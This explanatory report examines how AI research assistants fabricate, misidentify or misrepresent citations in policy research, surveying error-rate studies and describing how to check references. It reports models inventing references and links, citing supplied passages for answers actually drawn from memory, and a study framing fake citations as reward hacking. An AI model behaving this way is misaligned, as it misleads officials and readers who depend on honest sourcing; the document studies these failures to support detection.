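# How accurately language models cite and represent their sources in policy research

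## What a citation does in a policy paper and how it can fail

Policy research collects and interprets evidence for people making public decisions. It includes briefings for ministers, impact assessments that estimate what a proposed rule would cost and achieve, consultancy reports that departments pay for, and submissions that charities and companies send to parliamentary inquiries. Nearly all of it relies on other people's studies, and citations connect its claims to those studies. Many people now draft these papers with an AI research assistant, a language model product that finds, reads and summarises sources. These assistants can make citation errors that are hard to spot in the text. For example, South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because the reference list contained fictitious sources, apparently AI-generated, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws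 AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

An author who cites a source promises that it exists, that readers can find it from the details given, that it contains what the author attributes to it, and that the author has not overstated its findings. Readers also tend to assume that the author has not left out studies with contrary findings, though a reference list cannot show this.

### Why officials seldom open the source

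Officials have little time to test these promises. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes policymaking as information processing in which attention is the scarce resource. According to a summary by the research blog The Social Care Elf, many Australian policy staff told researchers that lack of time to read studies was a significant barrier to using them. In Britain, Talbot and Talbot surveyed senior civil servants for *Sir Humphrey and the professors* (2014) and found a preference for "pre-digested" research, with 79% accessing research through reports and 61% through newspapers and weeklies. About 55% also claimed to use academic journals, which surprised the researchers because civil servants had told them that departments could hardly afford the subscriptions. Only 8% of those invited replied, so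 the true share using journals may well be lower.

*Telling policy stories* (Stevens, 2011) draws on six months that Stevens spent in 2009 as an adviser in a British policy team, where people usually looked for evidence through Google. For one document, he drafted a short estimate of the scale of a problem, with caveats. Colleagues quickly removed the caveats, and one of them then defended the figures to another department on the ground that an academic had produced them. The published version carried a headline estimate with no supporting evidence, repeated from an earlier government report. This was one team in a politically charged field, before language models, but it shows how a source can give a figure authority even when nobody reads the source.

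People who write policy research are also short of time. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research programme for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office allows six days of desk research for a rapid evidence review and twenty for a report on emerging issues. Six days for a review with 50 references comes to less than an hour per source, including writing, which makes an AI research assistant appealing. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 surveyed US federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. A finding may therefore pass through one model when the author writes and another when an official reads the paper.

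### Three ways an AI research assistant produces a citation

An assistant can produce a citation from memory, from a web search, or from documents the user supplies. UNSW's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) describes Australian officials who use ChatGPT much like a website search, and agencies that build knowledge bases from their own policies, legislation and procedures. References from all three sources can look identical, so a writer needs to know where a citation came from to know which errors to expect.

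When a model cites from memory, it has no document to consult, so it writes the reference piece by piece from patterns in the text it learned from. *GhostCite* (2026) attributes fabrication to the rigid template that references follow. The model combines authors, venues and technical terms that are likely in a given field, and the result has the right form whether or not the work exists. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) examines one such reference. Asked for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 offered a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The article does not exist, although the journal is real, both surnames belong to real marketing researchers, and the title resembles that of a real paper.

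Language models reproduce references to famous works far more accurately than references to obscure ones. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and found that it gave the bibliographic details almost word for word once a paper had about 1,000 citations. This helps policy research less, because it often needs obscure sources, such as the evaluation of a local scheme or a ministry's statistical bulletin.

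*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason for this kind of error. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. The paper's example is birthdays, and the volume and page numbers of a little-read report are similar. The paper shows that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

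Asking a language model for references can lead to more fabricated or unsupported citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Nine had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For those nine, requesting at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation from 34% to 74%. Both percentages are higher than ordinary use would produce because a third of the questions had no real work to cite. None of the models was close to the most capable available.

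The best models of late 2026 do much better, at least on some material. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of their citations when citing from memory. But a statute book is a finite, public text, so the same models may do worse on working papers and agency reports.

In products with web search, the model receives pages fetched from the web, a step called retrieval. A deep research agent runs many searches on its own and returns a long report with citations. Retrieval makes wholly invented works less likely, since the model has real pages to cite, but it does not rule out invented details. Even with real search results available, commercial models and deep research agents invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).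 A model can also rely on a real page that is a poor source. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*). Checking that the page existed would not have revealed the error. Paywalls can cause less noticeable errors. A search tool that cannot get past one may miss a critical paper, as Avis and colleagues note from earlier research, or may give the model only an abstract.

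Users have the tightest control over a model's sources when they supply the documents themselves. AVA, an assistant that answers policy questions from a curated collection, cites individual pages, and users said in *Learning from AVA* (2026) that they could click through and confirm a claim at once. Such an assistant can miss anything outside its collection. The model may also still answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents).

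In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory while citing a supplied passage. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one in every passage they supplied, then asked the question again. A model that still gave the old date must have taken it from memory. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, all small open models, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these answers, although no supplied passage contained the old date. The rate of answering from memory depended on how far the date was moved. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. The worrying case for policy work is a revised official figure that replaces a well-known one. A user could upload the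 new bulletin and end up with a paper that gives the old figure but cites the new bulletin.

The passage cited in a post-rationalised citation sometimes does support the claim. But because the answer came before the evidence, contrary passages in the same folder had less chance to change it. Training for correct answers does not seem to prevent this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared a model with three search agents whose further training had rewarded correct answers. On Wikipedia-based questions, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful, and the agents did no better than the model.

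### Kinds of citation error

Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, rank citation errors for university examiners by how hard they are to detect. Works that do not exist are the easiest to detect, followed by references that mix true and false details, and then real works that do not support the claim. An official reading a policy paper also needs to distinguish a source that doesn't address the point from one whose finding the author has overstated, and to allow for relevant evidence left out of the paper.

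In an invented example, a draft paper claims that free bus passes help unemployed people into work. Harlow and Singh published a trial of this in one city in 2022. After three months, 23% of jobseekers under 25 who received a pass had found work, compared with 20% of those without one. The pass made no difference for older jobseekers. The draft can go wrong in the following ways, listed from easiest to hardest to detect.

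| Kind of error | What the draft cites for the claim | What is wrong | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | "Singh and Harper (2023), *Free Transit and Employment*" | No such work exists | Search for the title |
| Misidentified reference | The trial's real title, with the wrong year and a link to another article | The trial exists, but the details lead elsewhere | Compare each detail with the publisher's record |
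| Unsupported citation | A real survey of bus passengers | The survey contains nothing about employment | Read the survey |
| Distortion | The Harlow and Singh trial | The effect appeared only among under-25s in one city | Compare the trial's result with the wording of the claim |
| Relevant work left out | The same trial, with its limits stated in full | A larger trial in four cities found no effect at any age | Search for studies the draft does not mention |

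An existence check means looking up whether a cited work is real and correctly identified. It catches fabricated and misidentified references, and someone who knows nothing about buses or labour markets can do it. A support check means reading the source to see whether it backs the claim. It catches unsupported citations and, if the reader is careful, distortion. Neither check would reveal the missing trial, because every citation in that version of the draft is sound.

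Researchers disagree about how to distinguish misidentified references from fabricated ones. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or journal as a slip, but counts a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter and calls a reference hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details, though it exempts minor formatting faults. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes papers that do not exist from real papers cited with corrupted details. This last distinction suits policy work best because an author can correct a garbled reference to a real study and the claim may stand, whereas a claim that rests only on a fabricated reference has no evidence behind it.

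### Why published error rates differ

Published error rates vary partly because researchers define errors differently. Most of the remaining variation comes from what they count. Suppose a report has 50 references and 120 claims that each cite one of them. One reference is fabricated and is cited for one claim. Another 12 claims cite real works that do not support them. Counting fabricated references gives an error rate of 1 in 50, or 2%. Counting unsupported claims gives 13 in 120, or 10.8%. Counting documents with at least one error gives 1 in 1, or 100%. The 2% figure leaves out 12 of the 13 unsupported claims because the works they cite are real. When claims cite several sources each, researchers often count claim-citation pairs (one claim and one source cited for it), which gives another figure.

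The share of documents with at least one fabricated reference also grows with the length of the reference list. If every reference had an independent 2% chance of being fabricated, a report with 50 references would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>) of containing at least one fabrication. At 0.2% per reference, the chance would still be close to 10%. In practice fabrications cluster, which lowers the share of affected documents. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, including seven in one paper.

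Naboulsi's rise from 34% to 74% is in the share of answers with at least one false citation. Asking for citations also raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48 across all twelve model versions. An answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one, so part of the rise could have occurred even if each citation were as reliable as before.

Citations that nobody can confirm or rule out also make fabrication harder to measure. Naboulsi's first automated lookup labelled 42.9% of 40,840 citations fabricated, 21.7% real and 35.4% unverifiable. Excluding the unverifiable ones raises the fabricated share to 66%. The lookup was crude, matching human judgement on only 46% of a sample, and Naboulsi added a second stage to correct it. But any study has to decide how to treat such citations, and *NitiBench+* excludes them.

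None of these rates distinguishes a passing remark from a material claim, meaning one whose failure would change the paper's conclusion or recommendation. In the report with 50 references, the fabricated reference might support a background sentence that the author can simply delete, while one of the 12 unsupported claims might be the estimate the recommendation depends on.

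## How often AI tools cite works that do not exist

Researchers measure how often a model invents works by asking it for references and looking each one up. In recent tests without web search, models have fabricated from about a tenth to nearly all of their academic references, depending mainly on the model and the topic. Tools that search the web cite real works more often, but many still give web addresses that never existed or cite real works with the wrong authors or title.

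### References written from memory

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports an early test. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, for short papers on 42 topics, each citing at least five scholarly sources. The topics included the effect of Brexit on the UK economy and the unintended consequences of China's one-child policy. They then searched databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 cited works. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Fabrication was most common among chapters in edited books, even for GPT-4, which invented 70% of the 23 it cited. Almost all the invented articles were attributed to real journals, so a familiar journal name did not show that an article existed.

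Those topics were broad, typical of first-year university essays in the United States. Policy questions are often narrower. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects fabrication. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Major depressive disorder has an enormous literature, while researchers have studied the other two much less.

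Asking a narrower question about the same disorder had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the share of fabricated references rose from 17% in a general overview to 46% in a review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fell from 32% to 24%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o wrote only one review of each kind per disorder, each with 17 to 36 references.

Linardon and colleagues also found that a working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article, for 33 of its 35 fabricated references. Of those DOIs, 21 led to real articles on unrelated topics. An official who clicked one of these links would have had to compare the titles to notice the mismatch.

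*GhostCite* tested 13 models from 13 companies, nearly all released in 2025. The researchers asked each for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science, then compared about 332,000 titles with bibliographic databases and web search results. Half of the references matched no real work. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest, at 95%. Among the better-known models, Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 22%, GPT-5 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Grok 4 Fast 80%. The automatic labels agreed with human checkers on 792 of 800 sampled references.

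This test was harsher than ordinary use because the models had to fill a list of fixed length rather than support a particular argument. People also discard some bad references before publishing. When the same researchers checked 56,381 conference papers, about 1% contained an invalid reference.

More recent models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of responses and got 31.8% correct in every detail. When the 26 models named a real paper, they usually gave the right journal and year. The typical mistake was to give the correct first author but invent the coauthors.

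GPT-4's 18% in 2023 and the 35.3% for 2026 models come from different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the technology has got worse. Walters and Wilder chose general topics with large literatures, while the biomedical test required complete bibliographic details in a specialised field.

### Why the rates range so widely

How often citations are fabricated depends a good deal on the model. Several of the models with the highest fabrication rates in *GhostCite* were small ones, such as Microsoft's Phi-4 (87%) and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B (79%), which have less room to store bibliographic details. But size doesn't explain all of the difference, since the flagship models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated citations more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

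A model can also achieve a low fabrication rate by listing the same famous papers every time. When the researchers repeated a request, DeepSeek's real references recurred more than any other model's, and the works that recurred most were well known. This may explain part of DeepSeek's low fabrication rate.

Fabrication rates differ widely between fields, even for a model with a low average. DeepSeek fabricated 3% of its references in computer vision and 53% in a miscellaneous category. In digital libraries, a small field, both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated more than 90%.

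The publication date matters at least as much. Of the references that models dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, and the share rose steadily to 99% for those dated 2025. The models' training data included few or no papers from 2025, but they still produced references with that date. Policy papers tend to need the latest evidence, and models without search are least reliable at citing it.

A model's fabrication rate can vary greatly with how much detail researchers ask for. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a test on surgery for a birth defect. But 34 of the 40 were vague mentions of guidelines, with no bibliographic details that a reader could check. *GhostCite* required an author, title, venue and year for every reference, and the same model fabricated 59% of them.

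GPT-5 shows a similar gap between tests. In *GhostCite*, it fabricated 51% of references. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the ordinary ChatGPT product answered questions based on American orthopaedic guidelines and fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7%. Orthopaedics has a large, well-indexed literature, and ChatGPT can search the web, which may explain much of the difference. Even in the orthopaedic test, the references still needed checking, because fewer than half were correct in every detail and only 8% of the questions produced a list with no errors.

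Finally, these studies define fabrication differently. *GhostCite* compared only titles, so it counted a real title with invented coauthors as valid and a real paper with a badly garbled title as invalid. Walters and Wilder required a close match on both title and authors, as did Linardon and colleagues. The same result can also be reported in different ways. Of the 176 references in Linardon's study, one could say that 80% were real, or that 56% were either fabricated or wrong in some detail.

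### Links from tools that search the web

*GhostCite* also included runs with web search switched on, which made no consistent difference. But the researchers accessed the models through a third-party service, whose settings may not have activated the search tools that companies build into their own products.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested whether 23,269 web links opened. The links came from answers that ten products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Depending on the product, 5% to 18% of the links did not open.

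A dead link may once have worked, because organisations redesign their websites and delete old pages. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved dated copies of web pages since the 1990s, to distinguish these links from invented ones. If the archive holds a copy, the page once existed, but if it has no copy from any date, the address probably never did. The 3–13% range given earlier for invented addresses comes from this test.

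| Product | Links checked | Did not open | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
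| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The Wayback Machine's archive is incomplete, so the method would label a real address invented if the page, say an obscure council report, vanished before it was copied. But the method also accepts any page that opens, even if it has nothing to do with the reference, as with Linardon's 21 misleading DOIs. Rao and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, but the gaps in the archive leave some doubt about that.

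A model may also have found a real report but invented the link, which makes the reference misidentified rather than fabricated. The 3–13% therefore can't be compared with Walters and Wilder's 18% to measure how much search has helped.

The archive had no copy of any dead link from the four GPT models in the table. A tool that copies addresses from search results should occasionally pick up a page that has since disappeared, so the lack of archived copies suggests that these models wrote some addresses from memory. The evidence is limited because each model produced at most a few dozen dead links.

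The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight other products. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than most of the ordinary search products did, so deep research does not necessarily make the problem worse. The length of the reports matters more to a reader. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report, of which about 15 would be invented at its error rate. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, with one or two invented.

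Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as they answered questions that experts in 32 fields had written. About 8% of the links did not open, though the rate varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4% in mathematics and 17% in healthcare. The links came from the products' search records rather than the text of their answers, and the researchers did not separate dead pages from invented ones. This larger sample is therefore mainly evidence about out-of-date search results.

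Most of these faults are easy to repair. The researchers wrote a small program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let the same three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because paywalls or anti-bot measures blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

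### Wrong details and wrong articles

*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Keplinger and colleagues asked five deep research agents for a literature review in dermatology. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to an identifiable work, but only about 70% were completely correct, so roughly a quarter pointed to a real work but had at least one detail wrong.

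The agents from Google (using Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Perplexity did far worse, with false authors or titles in 47–50% of their references. Wong and colleagues call these references fabricated, though a more careful definition would count a real title with false authors as misidentified. The test covered one review topic, so it allows only a rough comparison of the agents. Still, Google's agent also had the highest rate of invented links in Rao's much larger sample.

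The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a real source. Researchers at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

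The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 often made up the URL even when it identified the right article, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT was wrong about 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and never declined to answer.

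Some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites, which made the task harder, although a tool could still have replied that it did not know. The task is also narrower than writing a report, so the 60% error rate is a poor guide to the references in a policy paper. But the task closely matches the common situation of an author asking an assistant where an unattributed quotation in an old briefing came from, and in early 2025 the answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

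### What search has cured and what it has not

Search prevents fabricated citations most reliably when the tool limits which works the model can cite. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), researchers showed models 30 papers and told them to cite no more than ten. At most 1.2% of each model's citations matched none of the papers shown. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both small, inexpensive models.

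Some academic search tools go further and don't let the language model write references. They retrieve records of real papers and use ordinary computer code to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, reviewed the research on Consensus, Undermind and Elicit and checked 100 references himself. He found that such tools almost never invent a work. In the hypospadias test, the medical search tool OpenEvidence fabricated none of its 47 references, while ChatGPT-4o fabricated 15% and DeepSeek 33%.

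General-purpose assistants are harder to judge as of December 2026. Rao, Keplinger and the Tow Center tested products older than the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 series, and current versions may well do better. But the five 2026 models in the biomedical test, which worked without web search, still fabricated references about a third of the time, so an official can't assume a model's references are real just because it was released recently.

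Even the specialised tools make other errors. Tay found that they repeat small mistakes from the indexes they search, such as a wrong detail in a paper's record, and sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

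## How to find non-existent references in a finished document

An author may discard many of an assistant's bad references before an official sees the finished document. Checking whether each reference exists can catch most of the bad ones that remain, and software can do much of this checking. But most of the references that software can't find turn out to be real, so someone has to look those up by hand.

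### The steps of the check

The checker first copies every reference out of the document and separates its title, authors, year, journal or publisher, and any identifier such as a DOI. Software often makes mistakes at this step. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a common extraction program that sometimes recovered only about ten references from papers listing 50, because it lost the list when the list continued onto another page. Comparing the number of extracted references with the number in the document, including any in footnotes, can reveal such omissions.

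The checker then searches for each title in a scholarly index such as Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, all free to use. Requiring an exact match would reject titles with typing errors, so software usually accepts a close one. Sakai and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and accepted a match if the count was at most a tenth of the longer title's length. This allows eight changes in an 80-character title, but turning "increases" into "decreases" takes only two, so a person should still compare the two titles.

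A DOI should lead to a page for the cited work. The checker has to read the title on that page, because a working DOI may belong to another article, as many did in Linardon's test.

Next, the checker compares the authors, journal and year with the publisher's record, because a title search alone would miss many bad references. The computing education audit *Testing Our Foundations* called 30 references hallucinated. Of these, 13 matched no existing work. The other 17 had real titles but at least some invented authors, which makes them misidentified references. One gave the right title, conference and DOI for a paper on AI code generation, but attributed it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

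A wrong year is usually less serious, since many studies appear first as a working paper and later as an article. Tay checked 100 references from academic search tools and found small errors in 14, mostly in the year or journal.

References that still have no match need to be searched for by hand. *Nature*'s news team first opened the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the cited journal's archive (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). The archive is especially useful because a reference usually gives a volume and page. If a different article is on those pages, at least part of the reference is wrong. If the archive is closed or incomplete, the checker can ask the author for a copy of the work.

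### Real works that look fabricated

Scholarly indexes mostly list journal articles, conference papers and academic books. Policy papers also cite government reports, laws, news stories and works in other languages, and a title search in these indexes will miss many of them even when the reference is correct.

Reports often have no DOI, and authors cite them in different ways. The computing education researchers sorted 828 suspicious references by hand and found that 150 were reports by working groups, task forces and professional bodies. One author credited a 2020 curriculum report to "CC Taskforce", while another credited it to four named people. The issuing body's website is a better place to look for a report, and the Wayback Machine may hold a copy if the body has removed it. A further 229 references were correct in the published paper but garbled in the publisher's database, which in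 one case had split the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

Scholarly indexes rarely include laws, and authors may cite a law by its short title, number or section. An official legislation database will show whether the law exists and contains the cited section. For news stories, the newspaper's own archive is the best source. Editors sometimes change a headline after publication, and if the headline has changed, searching for the reporter's name and the date may find the story.

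A reference to a foreign-language work may give a translated title when the index lists only the original. *Nature*'s team could not decide about 13 of the 100 publications it checked by hand, partly because they cited articles in regional journals that do not publish in English. Searching for the original title, or for the author's name in its original script, may help. Someone who reads the language will often do this faster.

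An invented report is harder to expose than an invented journal article because a real report may be missing from every scholarly index. It helps to ask where the cited work should appear. Grounded AI, the company whose software *Nature* used, treated a missing paper as especially suspicious if scholarly databases cover the journal it supposedly appeared in. By the same reasoning, failing to find an article attributed to a major economics journal is strong evidence of fabrication, while failing to find a council report is weak evidence until the checker has checked with the council.

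The number of missing references in a document also matters. Sakai and colleagues audited 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers. They checked each paper's flagged references by hand until they found one that didn't exist or had checked them all. Only 295 of the flagged papers (10%) had a non-existent reference.

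| References flagged in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed non-existent reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 100% |

A single flag usually came from a scanning error or an unusual title. But checking only the papers with many flags would have missed most of the papers with non-existent references, since 199 of the 295 confirmed cases had just one or two. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. A check of policy papers will flag more real references by mistake than this one did, because Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that mentioned well-indexed conferences or arXiv, the main archive for computer science preprints (papers that authors post before peer review).

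### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest check so far of whether references exist. It covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (a biology archive), SSRN (working papers in social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). The researchers searched only for titles, and most of the references without a match had an ordinary explanation.

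| Step | Share of references still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Search for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 4.9% |
| Use GPT-4o-mini to set aside references that are probably not academic works | 2.33% |
| Extract the remaining titles again and repeat the search | 1.54% |

More than half of the references that failed the first search were probably news stories, websites and other non-academic sources. Extracting titles more accurately resolved another sixth. The researchers then searched for the rest in Google Scholar, which has wider coverage.

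Excluding non-academic sources made sense for an audit of scientific papers, but an official checking a policy paper needs to include them. Otherwise, an invented ministry report would be excluded before anyone checked whether it existed.

Some references still unmatched after the Google Scholar search were real works that no index listed, or titles that the software had misread. Zhao and colleagues could not check them all by hand, so they compared each archive's unmatched share with its earlier level. That share had been fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They treated the steady level as their method's normal failure rate and counted only the rise above it.

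Suppose 1% of an archive's references went unmatched every year up to 2022, and 1.4% in 2025. The estimated share of fabricated references in 2025 would be 0.4%. Five of every seven unmatched references that year would still be ordinary matching failures, so the method can estimate how common fabrication is in an archive but can't establish whether a particular reference is fabricated.

These were the estimates for August 2025:

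| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

The researchers estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that this was when assistants began to search for literature and supply citations, rather than just polish prose.

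SSRN is the closest of these archives to policy research, and its rate is about one reference in 52. Fabricated references are spread unevenly across papers. The share of SSRN papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by two percentage points over the period, compared with a tenth of a point on arXiv, so a small group of papers accounts for much of the SSRN rate. But an otherwise sound bibliography can also easily contain a fabricated reference, since the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by more than seven points.

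The estimates are accurate only if ordinary failures were as common after 2022 as before. If authors also started citing more web pages and obscure reports that GPT-4o-mini failed to set aside, some of the rise would not be due to fabrication. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because unmatched references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

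Searching only for titles underestimates the number of non-existent references, because a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. Zhao and colleagues think such cases are relatively few. They made up 17 of the 30 in the computing education audit, although its researchers were specifically looking for mismatched authors.

### Why the Lancet audit found a lower rate

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

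Topaz and colleagues started from identifiers instead of titles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how their software fetched the official record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference. If they didn't match and several filters found no innocent explanation, the software searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It labelled the reference fabricated only if none of the four listed the work. If it found the work under a different identifier, it classed the mismatch as a reference error.

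The figure of one paper in 277, or 0.36%, is not directly comparable with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues found in the same archive, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of references. Tay gives the *Lancet* result for early 2026 as 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.015% of references, about an eighteenth of Zhao's rate.

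Much of the gap probably comes from the references Topaz and colleagues left out. They checked only those with a PubMed identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million. A non-existent work has no identifier of its own, so they could catch a reference to one only if it carried another work's identifier. They then used the filters and the four databases to remove doubtful cases. As a result, 91% of the references they labelled fabricated really were, CIDRAP reports. But they did not estimate how many fabricated references they had missed, according to a summary in Practical Neurology.

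One in 277 is therefore best read as a minimum for biomedical papers. *Nature*'s analysis, which was not limited to references with PubMed identifiers, found a higher rate for 2025. Grounded AI's software ranked about 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references were, and *Nature*'s news team checked the top 100. The team found that 65 of them, or about one in 62 of all the publications ranked, cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the flagged references were genuine. The software also found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, so the true rate was probably higher.

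### What moderators and journals miss

Policy researchers often take references from the bibliographies of preprints and journal articles, and may assume that someone has already checked them. On arXiv, volunteer moderators screen submissions with the help of software, but they do not routinely audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were clearly rejecting some of the worst papers, perhaps for other faults, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted were in papers they accepted.

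Journals also failed to catch most non-existent references before publication. The researchers checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there.

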